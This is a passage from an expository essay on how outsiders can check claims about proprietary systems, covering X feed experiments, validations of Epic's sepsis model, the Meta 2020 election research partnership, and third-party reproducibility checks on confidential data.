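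Recording real users' feeds solves the problem of realism. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a reverse-chronological baseline and found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side. But a recording can't show that a feed changed anyone's views, because people who see angry posts may have been angrier to begin with. To show that, researchers have to assign feeds at random.

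Some platforms make independent testing easy. Bluesky, a social network, lets people install feeds written by outsiders, and *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) reports an experiment that gave Bluesky users different feeds for eight weeks. X offers less choice, but in 2023 its users could switch between For You, an algorithmic feed, and Following, a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they follow.

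### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues used that switch to run their experiment. Through the survey company YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and surveyed them before and after. About a fifth of participants dropped out, at almost the same rate in both feeds, leaving 4,965 who completed both surveys.

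The study contains two experiments. One measures the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and the other measures the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who had been using X's default. The table gives the differences from people who kept their original feed, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
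|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 (−4.2 to 1.0) |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 (−1.2 to 3.1) |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 (−3.7 to 1.7) |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 (−4.0 to 2.4) |

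(The paper states the intervals for switching on. Those for switching off are approximate and follow from its published rates, group sizes and P values.)

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on raised the conservative score by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). Switching off, tested in the larger of the two experiments, changed it by 0.02. The reported P value implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a fall as large as the 0.12 rise. Neither switch detectably changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

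The team thinks the algorithm has this effect by changing whom people follow. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the For You feeds it recorded and 14.6% of the chronological ones. People who switched the algorithm on became 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts (0.5 to 7.0). Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they kept seeing posts from them. This would also help explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. But the people in the first experiment had deliberately chosen a chronological feed, and they may differ from everyone else in ways the survey didn't measure. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics left the results much the same, which is some reassurance but can't rule out differences in personality.

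### How well the team could see what happened

Gauthier and colleagues mostly had to ask participants which feed they used, whereas a company has a record of each user's feed on each day. In the final survey, 85.4% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. If all the others had used the opposite feed throughout, the measured differences would be 85.4% − 14.6% = 70.8% of the full effect. Non-compliance of this kind makes an algorithm's effect look smaller than it is, so it can't be the reason the study found one.

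The team could observe the setting directly for a much smaller group. It offered extra money to anyone who would run a Chrome extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. In the first survey, 784 people ran it, and in the second, 599 did, or 12% of the final sample. Among extension users, 89.2% were on their assigned feed. That is reassuring, but the extension detected the setting only when someone ran it, and people willing to run it were probably more conscientious than the rest. The team urges caution about its results on how the experiment changed the content of feeds, since they come from the 599.

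The evidence on followed accounts comes from donated data. Participants could share their X usernames, without payment, so that the team could collect the public lists of accounts they followed. The team obtained lists for 2,387 people, slightly under half the sample.

### What an independent team can release

Gauthier and colleagues posted anonymised survey data with one row per participant, the variables they derived from feeds and accounts, and their analysis code. They removed usernames, post text and lists of followed accounts to protect participants' privacy.

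The offer study gives readers only four totals, but this one lets them rerun the regressions, drop a group of participants to see whether the result survives, or try a different definition of a conservative opinion. The labelling of posts and accounts is the main thing they can't check. The team used the language model Llama 3 to label each one as conservative or liberal and tested the labels against human judgement, but it deleted the text needed to repeat that step.

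The release contains no part of X's recommender, because the team never had it. It is therefore no more useful than a typical company study for checking the recommender itself, but it is much more useful for checking the analysis, since companies usually withhold the individual-level data and often the script as well.

### Re-ranking posts in the browser

Switching between feeds changes everything at once. To isolate one kind of post, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The extension intercepts the For You feed before it appears and sends it to a server, where a language model checks each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these features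 counts as hostile.

The team ran two experiments in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one, which had 727 participants, and inserted extra hostile posts in the other, which had 529. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds passed through the same software without re-ranking, so everyone had the same delay of about three seconds. The extension changed nobody's ranking for the first three days, which gave a baseline, and the treatment then lasted seven days.

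Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). In the first experiment, those with 91% less exposure to hostile posts than the control group ended 2.11 degrees warmer (0.15 to 4.06). In the second, those with 23% more exposure ended 2.48 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). In short surveys inside the feed, these participants also reported about five points less anger in the first experiment and five points more in the second, but no effect on emotions was detectable the day after the experiment ended.

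Both intervals for warmth come close to zero. Based on a pilot with 70 people, the team had planned for a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees. But the published intervals imply standard errors of 1.0 and 1.2 degrees, which means the actual chance was only slightly better than even. Either result alone would be weak evidence, but together they are more convincing because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the team had predicted.

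Gauthier and colleagues found no such change in hostility between the parties. The two findings are compatible because X's own two feeds differ modestly in many respects, whereas the extension removed nearly all of one kind of post. But Piccardi and colleagues measured the effect of their own ranking, so their experiment does not show whether X's algorithm favours hostile posts. An extension can rearrange only the posts that the platform sends it, so for the second experiment the team had to use hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

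Across the two survey platforms the team used, 5,626 people began and 1,256 finished. Paying the finishers $20 each cost about $25,000, excluding screening, software and servers. On one platform, 4,293 people started the screening and 1,753 installed the extension. The others couldn't, mainly because they were using phones or unsupported browsers. The team also excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political. The result therefore applies to Democrats and Republicans who use X on a computer and see a fair amount of politics there.

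The University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) reports that the team has released the tool's code so others can test their own rankings. The team's data release, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), contains individual survey answers and the analysis scripts. Its repository allows at most three demographic details per person, so the team removed participants' ages. Without them, three of the scripts no longer reproduce every published number exactly. Privacy makes this gap unavoidable, and the team handled it well by marking the affected analyses and supplying the output with and without age.

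### The values study

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used an extension only to record the For You and Following feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They had also surveyed these users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and they then scored the posts on the same values.

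The accounts that people chose to follow generally matched their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values. In *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, an article for Fast Company Middle East, the researchers attribute this to replies. They explain that people mostly like posts they agree with but often reply to posts they object to, and that X's algorithm learns more from the replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

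Observation alone can't establish this claim about a particular component, and the researchers did not change how much replies counted to see what happened. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said only that there "does seem to be some evidence" that the algorithm learns more from replies.

Better evidence came from X, whose 2023 ranking weights counted a reply far more than a like. After the study appeared in August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait". Bier said this was no longer true because, a month earlier, the company had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends. Bier also said ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. So the study was probably right about 2024 but may be out of date for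 2026. To test whether ragebait fell that much, outsiders would have to collect feeds again.

### Hospitals test a closed model on their own patients

Outside social media, customers can sometimes test a closed system more easily than researchers can test X. Epic Systems sells hospitals record-keeping software and a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Like Google's mammography system, the model is proprietary but not a recommender. A hospital that runs it has both the model's scores and records of its patients' outcomes, the kind of data that Google's critics requested but did not get.

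The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. In 2021 a University of Michigan team tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

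Both sides may have calculated correctly, because they measured the model's performance differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted the cases hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by using data that reflect doctors' existing concern. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came too late to help. A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024), found the model no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before treatment or tests.

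At other hospitals, validations of the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to the introduction to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic's figure was therefore attainable somewhere, but a hospital that relied on it would probably have seen worse performance than it expected.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This time the results supported the vendor's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, although the only source the team could cite for those figures was a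 Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees. False alarms remained common. At the team's thresholds, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. On Epic's advice, the team also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

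Doctors at the four health systems saw the alerts, which may have changed whom they tested and treated, and therefore who counted as having sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this by running the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, without showing doctors its alerts. Over 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

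The mix of patients mattered even more than the definition. With the definition that gave an AUC of 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. They are easy to score correctly, so including them raises the overall AUC. A vendor and a hospital could therefore publish quite different figures for the same model without either making a mistake.

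Readers still have to trust part of the hospital studies, because the patient records stay with the hospitals. In the four-system study, each site analysed its own data and shared only the results. But the hospitals are Epic's customers, so they have good reason to find out whether the alerts work.

### What outside tests cannot reach

An outside test measures a whole system, so several components can usually explain the same result. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded, but only 11.3% in the For You feeds. X might penalise posts with links, its model might predict few replies to news, or its search for candidates might favour entertainers. Only X can tell these explanations apart, because doing so requires changing one component while leaving the rest alone. Released code can rule out some explanations, as it did with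 replies.

The result also applies to X's feed as it was in summer 2023, when Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment. By the time they published in February 2026, X had rebuilt the feed once and then rewritten it again. A company can change its algorithm during an experiment without telling anyone. Random assignment still keeps the comparison fair, but the measured effect is then an average over versions that nobody outside the company can identify.

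An outside test also can't reproduce a company's own numbers. Suppose the app in the offer study let users turn the recommender off, and researchers paid them to keep it on or off. The researchers would need about 40,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.6-point effect. Paying each person $10, the amount Gauthier and colleagues paid their most active participants, would cost $800,000.

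Even then, they would have replicated the study without checking the firm's own count of acceptances. Only someone with access to the firm's records can check that count.

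## Studying a recommender under an agreement with its owner

Outsiders usually need a company's consent to check its records, and the university partners in the offer study would have had to sign an agreement to get it. The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study is a real and unusually well-documented collaboration of this kind. Academics worked with employees of Meta, which owns both platforms, while an independent observer watched. The study's best-known experiment was later disputed because Meta had changed the Facebook feed while the experiment was running.

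### Who did what

Researchers at Meta proposed the project to Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, and the two chose 15 more academics. When Facebook (2020), as Meta was then called, announced the project that August, it promised not to pay the academics or restrict their questions or conclusions.

The table combines two descriptions of how the teams divided the work, one from the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* and one from *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a paper the project produced.

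| Stage | Meta | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Helped design the studies; could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds | Chose the questions; had the final say on the analysis plans |
| Money | Paid for recruitment, participants and data collection | Took no pay from Meta for the project; found other funds for research assistants |
| Data collection | Collected the platform data; hired NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to run the surveys | Had no contact with participants |
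| Data preparation | Wrote the code that turned raw platform records into tables | Reviewed and approved that code |
| Analysis | Analysed the data | Analysed the data, but without the raw records |
| Publication | Commented on drafts; could not block results | Wrote the papers; the lead academics had the final say on the text |

The academics had no access to raw data because they refused to become temporary Meta employees, which is how outsiders usually get it. Several of them, including Stroud and Tucker, do list research funding from Meta in the advertising paper's disclosures, though.

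ICPSR, an archive at the University of Michigan, opened the project's data to other researchers on July 27, 2023, the day the first four papers came out (*Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available*, 2023). The datasets cover participants' survey answers and their exposure to and interactions with posts linking to civic news sites. Researchers can analyse them only inside the archive's secure online system. According to the application guide from SOMAR, the part of the archive that holds social media data, the lead researcher must have a doctorate or similar degree and work for a university or a non-profit research body. The applicant also needs ethics documents and an agreement signed by the institution.

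SOMAR lets applicants choose reproducing a study as their purpose, so a sceptic who qualifies can rerun the published analyses. But the sceptic would start from the tables that Meta's code produced and could not check how that code handled the raw records.

### The chronological-feed experiment

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on whether the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram affects what people see and believe. The researchers randomly assigned users either to keep the usual algorithmic feed or to see the newest posts first. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, a period that included the US presidential election on November 3.

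The participants were US adults who responded to an invitation at the top of their feed and agreed to complete five surveys and share records of their activity. In a companion experiment on Facebook, only 1.3% of the 14.6 million people invited gave their consent, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). The team weighted the results by characteristics such as predicted ideology and days active to represent users more broadly, but weighting can't fully correct for any unmeasured differences between volunteers and other users.

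The volunteers were also heavy users. Those who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut their time by about a fifth, since 1.37/1.73 = 0.79. (Iyer gives the reduction as 73%, apparently by mistaking the comparison with average users for a comparison between the two groups.)

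The chronological feed also changed what people saw. The changes in this table are relative, so the 15.2% increase in political content on Facebook is a rise from 13.5% of the feed to about 15.6%.

| Content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
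| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The later dispute centred on the finding that Facebook's algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This is the same result as the 68.8% increase, but expressed relative to the chronological feed. If the algorithmic feed has 100 untrustworthy posts, the chronological feed has about 169 in the same total number of posts, and 100 is about 41% less than 169.

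Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on people's positions on political issues, their hostility towards the other party or their political knowledge. Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why. Three months may have been too short, and people also get information elsewhere. The experiment also couldn't remove the algorithm's influence entirely, because participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which affected the posts those friends saw and shared.

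### Meta's emergency changes

Around the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 temporary changes, which it called "break glass" measures, to Facebook's feed to limit the spread of false claims about election fraud. Participants with the algorithmic feed were using the changed system, but Guess and colleagues did not report the changes in their paper. If the measures took effect on election day, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

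In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) warned that readers might attribute effects of Facebook's emergency algorithm to its ordinary one. To estimate the effect of the emergency changes, they used the Facebook URLs dataset, which Meta had released separately. They classified more than a thousand news sources by published ratings of factual accuracy and tracked the weekly views of each class. From November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months.

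One can't simply subtract 24 from 40.9. The first figure compares Facebook's feed with itself at other times, and the second compares two feeds over the same three months. But a reader can combine them with some assumptions. Suppose the chronological feed shows 100 untrustworthy posts for every 59.1 in the algorithmic feed, and the emergency changes reduced only the algorithmic number, by 24% on 51 of the 91 days. Averaged over the experiment, that is a reduction of 0.24 × 51/91 = 13.5%. Without the changes, the algorithmic feed would have shown

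59.1/(1 − 0.135) = 68.3

untrustworthy posts, or about 32% fewer than the chronological feed instead of 41% fewer. Even if the changes had applied throughout the experiment, the number would have been 59.1/0.76 = 77.8, which is still 22% fewer. To account for the whole difference in only 51 days, they would have had to remove about 73% of untrustworthy posts.

On these assumptions, the emergency changes exaggerated the ordinary algorithm's advantage but did not create it. The estimate of 24% is uncertain because it comes from a comparison over time with no control group, and the election also changed what people posted. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop. A change in ranking could also alter which links pass the dataset's cut-off. Finally, Bagchi and colleagues rated news sites, whereas Guess and colleagues counted anything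 from sources with two or more reports of misinformation.

Guess and colleagues replied that the changes affect how widely their results apply, but not whether the experiment was valid. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, they accepted that the results "might have been different" under a different algorithm. Their original paper had included a similar caution about other ranking systems.

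The researchers are right that random assignment kept the comparison fair, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of replacing the feed Facebook ran that autumn. But their abstract calls that feed "the default algorithms", which most readers would take to mean Facebook's normal feed. Bagchi and colleagues gave good reasons not to read it that way, though they did not show that the normal algorithm spreads more misinformation than a chronological feed, and they had no data on anyone's opinions. The finding that political attitudes did not change therefore holds for the feed of late 2020, but nobody knows whether it would hold for the normal one.

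The experiment's records could settle much of the dispute. If they give the date of each view, a researcher could make one randomised comparison of the two groups before November 3 and another afterwards. If the algorithmic feed had contained 30% less untrustworthy content before the election and 50% less after it, the emergency changes would be the most likely reason the gap grew. For a more precise analysis, the researcher would need to know when Meta switched each of the 63 changes on and off. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public doesn't know these dates for most of them.

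The same changes make a newer paper from the project harder to interpret. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed posts by repeat publishers of misinformation from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Their exposure to these posts fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes measured on each platform changed. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, objects in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that Meta had already reduced such content for everyone. The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

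The emergency changes probably widened the difference between the two groups' feeds in the chronological-feed experiment, but they narrowed it in this one, which made any effect on beliefs harder to detect. Researchers can't repeat this experiment on Facebook in the United States today, because it relied on outside fact-checkers, which Meta stopped using there in April 2025.

### Wagner's verdict

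Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. He attended about 350 online meetings, read drafts and internal documents, and conducted 41 interviews with members of both teams. In an interview for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he called the studies trustworthy but said that the project should not be a model for others. The academics had worked independently, but he described this as "independence by permission" from Meta.

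Much of his evidence concerns what the academics could study. Some wanted to invent and test new features that might reduce polarization. Meta refused, so the experiments could only remove or rearrange what was already on the platforms.

The academics also depended on Meta's researchers to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who follows whom, which matters for understanding how content spreads, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible, and that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

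Meta also influenced which results the public saw first. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments before other papers, and had told Wagner they expected those experiments to show the smallest effects. The first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. Meta's researchers may have had an innocent reason for recommending this order, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. But some less flattering results took much longer to appear. A 2026 paper listed on CSMaP's *US 2020 Election Study* page found that networks of deceptive accounts had reached at least 37 million American Facebook users during the 2020 elections.

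Meta denied that the academics had lacked independence. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that they had "full operational and intellectual independence" (Clegg, in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*). He pointed out that Meta had not paid them and could not restrict their findings, that both teams had registered their plans in advance, and that other researchers would be able to check the data.

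Clegg's case is strong on publication. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), another paper from the project, confirms that Meta could not block results, and Wagner reported no case in which it had suppressed one. But the claim of operational independence is wrong, because the academics couldn't open the raw records and didn't always know which data they could request. Tucker defended the project in an interview with Times Higher Education, saying it had shown the value of giving outsiders access to platform data. Wagner agrees that the academics could not have written these papers without Meta. That is a good reason to want access, but it doesn't follow that the company should decide who gets it and on what terms.

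Clegg also used the papers to argue there was little evidence that Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. *Science* objected to this interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal, adding that no serious researcher blames social media alone. Meta had wanted to publish the statement before the papers came out but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested.

### Terms to ask for

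Researchers have the most influence before they sign the agreement, because the company wants the credibility that outside academics bring. The Meta project suggests five things they should ask for.

A dated log of system changes would have prevented much of the dispute over the emergency measures. For each change, the log should record when the company switched it on and off, its purpose and which experimental groups it affected. The company should also record which version of the system each participant used each day. It could do all this without revealing ranking weights or code. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could deliberately improve its algorithm while it knows researchers are watching. A log kept by the company can't rule this out, but leaving out a change would breach the agreement, and outsiders could look for unexplained jumps in other data, as Bagchi and colleagues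 did.

The researchers' pre-registration, the analysis plan they file before seeing the data, should also specify the system's version and production configuration at the start of the study. Allcott and colleagues registered a plan that fixed their outcomes, subgroups and statistical tests. Such a plan stops researchers from picking the analysis with the most striking result, but it doesn't stop the recommender from changing. The plan should therefore also commit the team to reporting results separately before and after any major change. A promise to freeze the system would be too much to ask. Meta had good reason to act against false claims of election fraud, and denying participants that protection to keep the experiment cleaner would have been hard to justify.

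Someone from outside the company should watch the extraction of the raw data. In the Meta project, the academics could read the code and watch some analyses by screen sharing, but even correct code gives wrong results if the table it reads is incomplete. The observer should see the number of rows at every step. In the offer study, that would have shown whether the firm started with 106,000 people in each group and removed 6,000. Participants who agree could also download their own records to compare with the extracted ones. The company should give the researchers a list of the data it holds before they choose their questions, to avoid another misunderstanding like the one over network data.

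Meta's terms on publication were mostly good, and other researchers should ask for the same final say over the text. The agreement should allow the company to request changes only to protect confidential or personal information, and should set a deadline for the company's review, which can otherwise delay a paper indefinitely. The academics should decide the order in which papers appear, and the company should not publish its own interpretation first. Wagner would also prefer that the company not be the only funder.

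Finally, the agreement should guarantee a deposit that critics can use, containing the group assignments, dates, exclusions, analysis code and change log. It should also say how long the data will remain available, because a deposit that lasts only a few years could disappear before critics need it. Bagchi and colleagues published their criticism four years after the chronological-feed experiment began, and papers from the project were still appearing in 2026. A separate study of the 2020 election by the American National Election Studies (ANES) includes Facebook data that researchers may use only with Meta's permission. According to the ANES (2023) codebook, the archive may have to remove those data when the agreement with Meta expires, by January 23, 2031 at the latest.

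## Having a trusted third party check what is withheld

The academics who worked with Meta also wrote the papers, so they had a stake in the results. A company can instead let a trusted third party, a person or body that took no part in the study, see the withheld material in confidence and report publicly on what it finds. The firm in the offer study could do this without publishing any ranking code or customer records.

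A third party can do three quite different jobs, and each supports a different claim.

| Job | What the third party needs | What a good result supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run the analysis | Individual-level data and analysis code | The published figures follow from those data and that code | The data may be incomplete or the analysis badly chosen |
| Inspect the system | Source code, production configuration, logs, internal documents, conversations with staff | The recommender in the paper is the one that ran, and the records are complete | The effect may have been a fluke; the company may have kept something back |
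| Test on fresh data | The working recommender and new users | The recommender has an effect of about this size now | The original count may be wrong |

A reader who learns that someone "independently verified" a study should find out which job they did.

### Re-running an analysis on confidential data

Economists routinely have third parties check results based on confidential data, because much of their research uses tax, income and health records that only accredited people may open. In *Certify reproducibility with confidential data*, Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues (2019) proposed that a trusted third party with access to such records certify the results. That year, two of them, Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin, set up cascad, a nonprofit agency in France, to do this. It works with CASD, a public body whose secure computers researchers use to analyse individual records from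 the French statistics office, the central bank and government ministries.

*The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* (Pérignon, 2024) describes how a third-party check works. The check has six steps, including the access rules that CASD adds for confidential data.

1. The reviewer gets permission to see the data. According to CASD, this usually comes from the Comité du Secret Statistique, the French committee on statistical confidentiality. The reviewer then works in a different secure environment from the researchers, which also means that a forgotten file on the researchers' machine can't help the code to run.
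2. The reviewer checks that the code, data, instructions and manuscript are all there and follow the guidelines.
3. The reviewer recreates the authors' computing environment, with the same operating system and the same versions of the software and libraries.
4. The reviewer runs all the code on the original data.
5. The reviewer compares every number in the tables with the new output, and the level, shape and position of every curve or point in the figures.
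6. The reviewer writes a report on each step, including any problems and discrepancies.

If a journal ordered the check, the report goes to its data editor, who decides whether the paper can appear or needs another round. Authors can also request a check before submission and send the certificate with the manuscript, as cascad's founders explain in Times Higher Education's *Data police force will help clean up research*. According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, the certificate covers only whether the code and confidential data reproduce the results in the tables and figures. The reviewer does not judge whether the analysis was sensible, and cascad accepts no liability if a result later fails to reproduce.

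Most economics journals that check papers use their own teams, typically a handful of PhD students under the data editor. The American Economic Association first turned to cascad because its data editor could not access some French records. By 2024 cascad had done about 80 checks for the 11 journals of that association and Britain's Royal Economic Society, and CASD reports more than 30 certifications on its own data. These numbers are small, but a shared checker avoids much duplicated work. Pérignon cites a count of 134 articles based on CASD data in 91 journals, and each journal would otherwise have needed its own accreditation. He also cites an estimate that one team serving 12 leading journals would cut the average cost of a check from $763 to $330.

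Re-runs often fail to reproduce the original results exactly. In the Fincap project, 168 research teams answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. When cascad ran the teams' code on the same raw data, it got exactly the same results only 52% of the time. Pérignon puts the success rate in studies of economics and finance at 14% to 52%, and attributes the failures mainly to bugs and missing code, data or information. So a failed first re-run of the offer study would not be unusual. The reader would need to know how far the new figure was from 0.6 percentage points, and whether the firm could explain the gap.

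A company's data may be harder to check than a government's. Pérignon says recreating the computing environment is among the most time-consuming parts of the work, and a company's analysis may depend on internal systems that exist nowhere else. The reviewer would then have to work on the company's own computers.

Some checks don't require giving a reviewer the data. Labor Dynamics Institute's *Reproducibility and confidential or proprietary data* raises the possibility of a network of "insiders" who already have access and could run the code for a journal. *Reproducibility With Confidential Data* (2023) describes a similar arrangement at Portugal's central bank. Outside researchers write their scripts on the bank's server using deliberately distorted records, which give results that are useless for research. Bank staff then run the finished scripts on the real records. This works well at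 a central bank, which gains nothing from a particular answer. If the firm in the offer study ran the script to check its own result, readers would still have to trust the firm.

### What a clean re-run misses

Suppose the firm started with 106,000 people in each group and made the lopsided exclusions described earlier. The reviewer receives a file of 200,000 rows, runs the script and gets 10.0% and 10.6%. These numbers match the paper's, so the certificate is accurate even though the recommender had no effect.

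A re-run would also have confirmed any sound analysis of American users based on the faulty version of the Facebook URLs dataset.

To catch errors like these, the reviewer has to start with the steps that produced the study file. The Labor Dynamics Institute's *Reproducibility when data are confidential*, a guide for economists, recommends including all the code in the replication package, even code that ran only inside a secure data centre. Its template has separate scripts for preparing the data, analysing them and producing the outputs that may leave the centre. In the offer study, the first script would apply the exclusions, so a reviewer who ran only the second would confirm little more than that a division was done correctly. Running the first script requires the firm's raw records, and someone still has to check whether those are complete.

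### Querying data without seeing them

CASD is a secure archive, like the one that holds the Meta election study's data. Because every user needs approval, few people can check any one study.

*Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy-Protected Data* (Evans, King and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that protects records without relying on researchers' good behaviour. The records stay on a trusted server. Researchers send it an analysis, and the server adds random noise to the result before returning it. The server also limits the number of runs, because a researcher who could repeat an analysis indefinitely could average out the noise.

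The guarantee is differential privacy. Take a dataset D and a second one, D′, that differs in one person's row. For every possible answer m, the system must satisfy

1 − ε ≤ Pr(answer m from D) / Pr(answer m from D′) ≤ 1 + ε

where ε is a small number chosen in advance. If ε is 0.1, no answer is more than about 10% likelier or less likely because of any one person's record. (In practice Evans and colleagues use a slightly looser version, which allows a tiny additional probability of a larger leak.)

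How much noise this takes depends on how far one person can move the result. The server therefore sets a cap, Λ, and reduces any larger value to Λ before it calculates an average. For N people, the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to

Λ / (N × ε)

The trade customer in the earlier spending example, whose 60,000 euros raised the treated group's average from 10.00 to 10.60 euros, shows why the cap matters. Suppose that with a cap of 200 euros the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 cent. To protect the trade customer equally well without reducing the 60,000 euros, it would need 300 times as much noise, or 3 euros, which would bury a difference of 60 cents. With the cap, and if nobody else spent more than 200 euros, the treated average becomes

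(1,000,000 + 200) / 100,000 = 10.002 euros

A researcher would see that the effect had vanished and conclude that it came from very large purchases, without learning who made them.

Caps also introduce bias, because they lower any average that includes large values. Evans and colleagues found no earlier study that tried to correct for both the noise and the cap. Their method corrects for both and calculates how uncertain the result is. When they used it to repeat the main analyses of two published articles, they reached nearly the same conclusions.

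A system like this would let any number of sceptics query the offer study's data. The noise added to protect customers can be small in a head count, because one person changes the count by at most one. A query for how many people the firm had assigned to each group would therefore return roughly 106,000, provided the firm had loaded the records before removing anyone. The method doesn't check whether the firm did so.

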